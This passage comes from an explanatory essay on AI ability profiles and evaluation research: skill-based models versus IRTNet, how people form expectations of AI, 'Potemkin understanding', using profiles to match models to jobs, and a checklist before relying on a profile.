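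"Mastery" means less here than the word suggests, because models that had mastered every required skill still got a typical problem wrong about half the time. Models without those skills got it right 15% of the time. A model's average mastery correlated at 0.96 with its accuracy, so most of what the profile adds is in the differences between skills. DeepSeek models, for instance, had an average mastery of 0.58 for common divisors and multiples but only 0.20 for vector operations.

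Researchers can also learn the rule from data. Arda and colleagues trained a small neural network to combine the skills, constrained so that raising a skill could never lower the predicted chance of success. They compared it with IRTNet, whose abilities have no names and can all affect every question. IRTNet predicted answers to new questions slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.72. But when they retrained each system from a different random start, the models' scores on a given SkillEval skill correlated at 0.96 between runs, while those on a given IRTNet ability correlated at about zero. Rotating IRTNet's abilities to match as closely as possible between runs raised its correlations only to between 0.10 and 0.43. IRTNet is therefore a reasonable choice for predicting answers to single questions, but its individual ability scores are too unstable to interpret.

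Stable names can still be wrong. GPT-4o-mini labeled which skills each question required. When three people with engineering degrees checked 780 of these question-skill pairings, the majority rejected about one in six.

### What people expect from a label

Renaming "logical reasoning" as "ability 7" would not change a statistical model's predictions, but it would probably change a reader's, since readers may use the label to guess how the AI model will do on untested tasks.

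In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked participants to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and let them change their estimate. Randomly chosen pairs of questions usually caused no change, so the team looked for pairs that did, and collected 18,972 examples across 79 tasks. They trained BERT to predict the changes and used its predictions to calculate how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight models.

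The results depended on how much mistakes mattered. People's expectations fitted GPT-4 best when users would rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, but worst when users had to be 99% sure, because its correct answers made people too confident about other questions. At the 99% threshold, though, the difference was tiny (0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best-fitting model, on a scale where 1 is perfect), and all eight models are now obsolete. The examples are more instructive than the ranking. People who saw Llama-2 70B answer an economics question correctly became more confident that it could do simple arithmetic, but the model then got the arithmetic wrong.

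Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people expect AI to struggle with the same tasks that people find difficult. Participants predicted how well ChatGPT would do on school mathematics problems. They expected it to do worse on problems that are harder for people, but its results were unrelated to human difficulty.

In another of their experiments, participants repeatedly chose between a person and the AI to solve easy and hard problems. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything and 55% found the best policy. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 15% ended up using it for everything and 73% found the best policy. Each group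 had fewer than 60 people, and none saw an ability profile, but the result suggests that presenting a model as humanlike can make its strengths harder to learn.

People also expect an AI that is good at one task to be good at others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that they expected this even after seeing evidence against it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. For every 10 points higher that participants rated its accuracy at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Similarly, the charity's staff might trust Model A more about the law after seeing it solve a hard logic puzzle.

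The evidence is mixed. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that made mistakes on either simple or complicated diagrams, then asked how much they would pay to use it. The researchers expected mistakes on simple diagrams to put people off more, because such mistakes are less humanlike. The average bids were $0.23 after mistakes on simple diagrams and $0.25 after mistakes on complicated ones, not a significant difference. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an unfamiliar pattern of mistakes if it is easy to learn. People rely on calculators, for example, without expecting them to hold a conversation. If this suggestion is right, a profile can be useful to readers without describing anything human, as long as it makes clear where the model fails.

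### Tests that rely on human misunderstandings

A label can mislead even when the test it is based on works well for people. A teacher can usually tell from a few questions whether a student understands haiku, because people misunderstand haiku in only a few ways. A student who thinks the middle line has eight syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that such tests are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people.

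In one study, seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. But models that had defined a concept correctly failed 40% of the time when they had to produce or edit an example of it. They also misclassified more than a quarter of examples, where guessing would get half wrong. GPT-4o, for example, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that they didn't. These models are old, and current ones may do better, but the same gap between defining a concept and using it could exist for concepts that nobody has checked.

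This is a good argument for testing whether models can both define a concept and use it, but a weaker one for requiring that their constructs resemble human ones. A test works if every misunderstanding a model might have would cause at least one wrong answer. A model could misunderstand haiku in a way no person ever has and still fail a well-designed test. Test designers therefore need to know how models go wrong, whether or not people go wrong in the same ways.

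### Using profiles to assign work

Prunty and colleagues wanted to help organisations decide which tasks to give to AI. They began with 18 abilities from psychology and cognitive science, such as working memory, planning and empathy. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate nearly 20,000 benchmark questions on how much of each ability they required. The two models' ratings hardly agreed for "attention and inhibitory control" or for prospective memory (remembering to do something later), so the team dropped both abilities.

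They merged the remaining 16 abilities into eight: language, semantic memory (general knowledge), episodic memory, social cognition, planning and simulating actions, instrumental reasoning, object permanence, and integrating and controlling information. They grouped abilities that the same questions tended to require, so the groups depend on which questions were chosen. A model that was good at one ability in a group and bad at another would get a single number for both.

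To find out what jobs require, the team used questionnaires from 410 employees in six kinds of work, from warehousing to programming. Each employee picked the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18. For each activity they imagined building a "robot helper", chose the five abilities it would need most, and divided 100 points among them. The points became weights *w*, which add up to 1, in a formula for the suitability *S* of a model with abilities *a*:

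log *S* = *w*₁*a*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*a*ₖ

This rule is compensatory. If the three abilities in the charity's profiles had equal weights, Models A and B would both score 3.

Yet when Prunty and colleagues estimated the models' abilities from benchmark answers, they used a rule that gives more influence to the weakest one:

*P* = *σ*(−log[average of e^(−(*a* − *d*))])

Without the constant, this gives Model A a 59% chance on the subletting question and Model B a 71% chance. Prunty and colleagues leave the choice of suitability rule to the user. When they varied how far strengths could offset weaknesses, the ranking of their six models changed for every activity, but mostly because neighbouring models with similar profiles swapped places. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came first on all 18 activities under the standard rule, lost first place on only one. For models that are level overall, like A and B, the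 choice of rule could determine which one the user picks.

The team tested the method on 20 simulated models whose true abilities they knew. The estimates correlated with the true values at 0.84 on average and 0.76 for the worst-estimated of the eight abilities. However, the team used the same rule to generate and analyse the simulated answers, so the results show that the method works if the rule is correct, but they don't test the rule itself. The job ratings were also consistent between employees of partner companies and people recruited online. Whether models with higher suitability scores do the actual work better remains untested.

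There are reasons to doubt that they always would. The employees rated how important an ability was, not how much of it the job demanded. A junior and a senior programmer might both give planning 30 points, although the senior needs far more of it. People may also overlook abilities they use without noticing. The employees rarely chose object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight, and it was the six models' weakest ability on average. If it had 1% of the weight, raising a model's level from 0 to 4 would add only 0.04 to log *S*, even if the model had previously failed every task that required it.

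Prunty and colleagues also point out that a profile can make a model look less suitable than it is. Programmers rely on planning and procedural memory, but a model may write good code mostly by matching patterns, so a low planning score could underrate it. Only results from real work could show how often this happens.

### When resemblance matters

Tenants need a model that gives them correct answers, even if it doesn't think like a lawyer. For some other purposes, though, the model must resemble humans.

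Equal scores are not enough to show that a model has human-like cognition. Ivanova recommends also comparing people's and models' mistakes, their performance on new tasks and their internal representations. Even to claim only that a model behaves like people, researchers need to know how people behave, and benchmark labels may not reflect this. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks of social, moral and common-sense judgement, and the participants' answers matched the labels only 69.7% of the time on average. One benchmark labels the sentence "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average. A model with a perfect score on that benchmark would be less human-like than one that disagreed with some of the labels.

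Comparing a model with human norms also requires its constructs to resemble human ones. Saying that Model A reasons better than 90% of lawyers requires measurement invariance, which means that the same score indicates the same level of ability in the model and in lawyers. It also requires testing real lawyers under similar conditions. Ivanova adds that researchers should state which people they are comparing a model with, since much of the psychological data comes from educated people in rich Western countries.

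A model that stands in for people in research is of little use unless it resembles them on questions people haven't yet been asked. This is hard to establish because a model may have memorised the results of a famous experiment from its training data without being able to predict those of a new one. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review by Anthis and others in which only one of 53 studies compared models' predictions on new scenarios with people's. A model that gives similar answers to people may be enough to forecast a survey, but to explain why people answer as they do, it would also have to arrive at its answers by a similar mechanism.

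### Checks before relying on a profile

- Find out what each number is relative to. Model A could rank near the bottom of a leaderboard and still reason better than almost any adult.
- Ask how the abilities combine, and test the rule on the task in question. The charity's two models had equal chances under one rule, but 20% and 90% under another.
- Make sure the numbers stay the same when someone repeats the analysis. IRTNet's predictions were good, but its ability scores were unrelated from one run to the next.
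- Read some of the questions behind each label. Models that could define a concept often failed to use it.
- Try the model on a sample of the real work. The suitability scores relied on employees' opinions of what their jobs require, which may leave out abilities that people take for granted.
- If a claim compares the model with people, look for data from people. On one of Ying and colleagues' benchmarks, participants agreed with the official answers only 45% of the time, slightly less often than if they had guessed.
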